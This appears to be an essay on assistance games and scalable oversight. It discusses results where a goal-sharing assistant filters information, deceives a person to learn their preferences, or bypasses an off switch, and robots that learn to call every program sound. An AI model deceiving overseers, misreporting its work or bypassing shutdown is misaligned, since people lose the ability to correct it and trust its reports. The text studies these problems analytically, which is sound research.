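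Sharing the person's objective gives an assistant a reason to reveal its errors. Suppose an assistant tries to install software on a machine with logging turned off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person declines and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the software works, which raises the average to 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

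However, an assistant with the right objective may sometimes *interfere with observations*, which Emmons and colleagues define as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They found three reasons for it to do so.

The assistant may know something that it can't say. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can communicate only through the list, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions. A person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

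The assistant may need to find out what the person prefers. For example, someone who cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processing might be choosing between two that aren't. The assistant can make one look like a graphics machine, see which the person picks, and use the answer in later decisions. This is much harder to defend than a filtered list, because the person chooses based on false information.

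The assistant may also expect the person to make mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, people who read the manual choose correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, so they get 3.86 on average. People who read the summary expect the better setting to be worth 4, choose it 98% of the time and get 3.93 on average. The assistant should therefore give them the summary. The gain is small and comes from the formula's assumption that people are careless when little is at stake. The calculation does not include the length of the manual.

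Emmons and colleagues proved that if the players can send each other unlimited messages without penalty, there is always an optimal pair of policies with no interference, even if the person takes everything at face value. They doubt this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and the players may misunderstand each other.

These results make an overseer's job harder. An assistant that removes incompatible versions to help and one that removes them to conceal a mistake may produce the same list. The overseer can forbid all filtering and lose some useful help, or allow it and have to find out why the assistant left something out.

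Partial observability also rules out the 2016 shortcut of having a single coordinator plan for both players, because each player may now keep learning things that the other doesn't know. Emmons and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of policies is then as hard as solving a general decentralised POMDP.

### An off switch with hidden information

The original off-switch game has the same limitation, because the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private information. The assistant still chooses between acting, switching itself off and waiting for the person's decision.

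In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is of an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and stops it. A person with version 2.0 expects 2 and allows it. The average over both versions is 1.

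The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The person then knows that a request for permission means new code, so they refuse it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The average is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

The best assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, although it shares the person's goal and the person never makes a mistake.

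Garber and colleagues proved that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, there is one in which it never waits. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant waits with both types of code if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but with only one type if the person knows the full number. The extra information allows the pair to follow a better plan with less asking.

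Messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never waits if it can send one more kind of message. But if it can report everything it has observed, there is again a best pair in which it always waits. In the file example, the assistant only needs to say whether the code is old or new. The person can then run old code on version 1.0 and new code on version 2.0 and refuse the rest, which raises the average to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

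That report is very close to what researchers on informed oversight wanted from a machine. It restores the person's control only if they know what "old code" implies. If the report were a long technical argument, the person might have it and still not know what to decide. So the promise that an uncertain robot will accept correction depends partly on solving a supervision problem.

### The cost of reaching agreement

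Even if all parties share information honestly, they may need to share an impractical amount. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proposed a framework intended to generalise earlier approaches to alignment, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) develops it further. In this framework, N participants, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. They agree on an objective when their estimates of its value differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

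Nayebi proved that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. With ten times as many objectives, this minimum is ten times as high, and with ten times as many participants it is a hundred times as high. More computing power doesn't lower it. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

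The framework covers both CIRL and methods of supervision. In Nayebi's comparison, CIRL assumes that the players start from the same prior, while amplification and debate do not. None of the three handles multiple objectives or many participants.

Another result is that rare disagreements are hard to find by sampling. If two participants disagree only about situations with a combined probability of one in a million, they may need to compare views on about a million random examples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations, and that scalable oversight should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. This is sensible advice for a supervisor with limited resources. However, the inference from sampling has an important exception, because a computer-checked proof can cover every possible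 input to a program without sampling.

Nayebi's analysis of participants with limited computing power includes the time people take to evaluate a case, so it covers the cost version of scalable supervision. But it assumes people can evaluate any case they are given, which leaves out the competence version. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a manager and a robot could agree on a wrong estimate.

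Other recent work on assistance games, including the 2026 papers by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, still assumes a well-informed human. Both papers are about communicating a goal more efficiently, and neither deals with a person who can't judge the result.

### A program and a breakfast

Two cases separate the problems more sharply than these models do.

In the first, a hospital manager needs a program that never shows one patient's records to another. The manager can state this requirement exactly. An AI system delivers ten million lines of code. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading it once would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and the manager might not recognise code that leaks records.

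A perfect method of supervision would help, but a perfect method for inferring goals would not, because there is nothing left to infer. If the manager could reliably find out whether a program leaks records, they could reject those that do, and developers could train the system on those verdicts.

Within the CIRL game, a robot with this goal would write the safest program it could, because its objective is the manager's own reward. But that objective is an assumption of the game. To train such a robot, developers need a signal that distinguishes safe programs from leaky ones, which the manager can't provide. Even a robot with the right objective could make a mistake that nobody would find.

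In the second case, someone has never said what they like but can judge any breakfast instantly and correctly. Supervision is easy, but the robot still doesn't know what to cook on the first morning. Six possible ingredients, each either on the plate or not, make 64 possible breakfasts, and trying one a day would take about two months. Suppose the person scores each breakfast, and the robot knows that every ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount. That knowledge is a simple human model, and it reduces the number of scores the robot needs from 64 to seven, one for an empty plate and one for each ingredient by itself. If the robot could infer the person's tastes completely, nobody would have to judge any breakfasts.

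The breakfast case is less clear-cut than the program case, however, because the robot could show the person 64 pictures and have an answer in a few minutes. Accurate judgments can replace a lot of inference if they take no effort and come before the robot acts. They can't replace it when there are too many options to show, as with 40 ingredients, which make about a trillion possible breakfasts. They also come too late if the person sees only the result, as when a robot has already thrown out a stack of papers.

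Neither problem, as ordinarily defined, therefore reduces to the other. Good supervision can achieve part of what goal inference does, though it requires many more judgments, whereas goal inference doesn't help the hospital manager. The strongest argument that supervision reduces to CIRL relies on a broader definition, in which solving CIRL means having built a robot that actually pursues the person's reward. Such a robot would need much less supervision, but this definition includes the problem of training it, which is a large part of what supervision is for.

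### Can the game include a limited supervisor?

Researchers can still put a limited person into an assistance game and ask whether the game then describes scalable supervision. They have already modelled some human limits. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a person who doesn't yet know which of several options is best and learns by trying them. In simulations, a robot improved the results of all four types of imperfect learner tested. But a robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked and made occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than having no robot.

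Adding an inspection that reduces the payoff is also straightforward. In an invented example, a robot writes a program that has an 80% chance of being sound. Using the program yields a payoff of 2 if it is sound and −10 if it is faulty. The person can inspect it first, which reduces the payoff by 1.

Use it unchecked: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4

Discard it: 0

Inspect it and find every fault: 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6

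Inspect it and decide no better than a coin toss: 0.5 × (−0.4) − 1 = −1.2

The game seems to express both versions of the supervision problem. In the cost version, the person can find the program's faults and should inspect it; in the competence version, the person can't find them and should discard the program. RLHF in which the person sees only part of what the machine does is also an assistance game, and Lang and colleagues used it to derive the kind of deceptive behaviour that supervisors worry about. They chose this model partly because people increasingly lack the time to examine everything a machine does.

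But if the robot knows whether its program is sound, it should tell the person, because in an assistance game they share the same reward. The person can then rely on the robot's report, use only sound programs without inspecting any, and earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the supervision problem disappears. A robot that learned to win approval might instead call every program sound, and its reports would tell the person nothing. An assistance game can describe a supervisor's limits, but its shared reward removes the robot's incentive to mislead the supervisor, which is one of the main reasons those limits are dangerous.

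Not seeing something also differs from not understanding it. The hospital manager could have the entire program on a screen and still not know whether it leaks records, whereas an ideal reasoner in a partially observable game would immediately know everything that follows from the code. A modeller can approximate the manager's limited understanding by assuming that the manager sees only a summary. This gives roughly the right result for one fixed level of understanding, but it can't represent a good explanation, which changes what the manager can judge without adding information that wasn't already on the screen. Debate and amplification both depend on such explanations.

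A partially observable game therefore accurately describes the experiments in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, which is where debate helped most. It doesn't describe judges who had all the information but lacked the skill to use it. Including the effort of thinking in the model, as Hadfield-Menell suggested, might cover these cases too, but none of the models described here represents that effort in enough detail to explain how a judge comes to understand a difficult argument.

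### Does describing the problem help to solve it?

There is a good argument for modeling supervision and goal inference together, since researchers could hardly have found the results above by treating them separately. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that when an agent hides errors, collecting more ratings can't help in some cases, and it identifies what the person would have to see instead. The logging example shows that an agent with the right objective would turn error messages on, so hiding them isn't an unavoidable result of partial observability. Garber and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a better-informed person will always get a more deferential machine.

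A sceptic can answer that a general enough framework can describe almost any problem without making it easier. Chess is a finite game, so a perfect strategy exists, but knowing that doesn't help anyone choose a move. Similarly, designers who describe their problem as an assistance game with a limited human would still need an accurate model of the human and a good prior, and even then finding the best policies is intractable in general.

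A neural network trained in an assistance game could score well without being uncertain about people's goals or aiming to learn them. It might instead have learned habits that happen to earn a high score with simulated people. Someone would have to find out whether it had, and they might not be able to tell from its behaviour.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the optimistic view. The combined models have explained failures, ruled out some tempting remedies, and led to better policies in a few toy cases. They also give fairly strong support to one practical recommendation, which is to show people the machine's observations, or at least let them question it about what they missed. Lang and colleagues note that questioning works only if people can access the machine's actual knowledge, which they describe as an unsolved problem.
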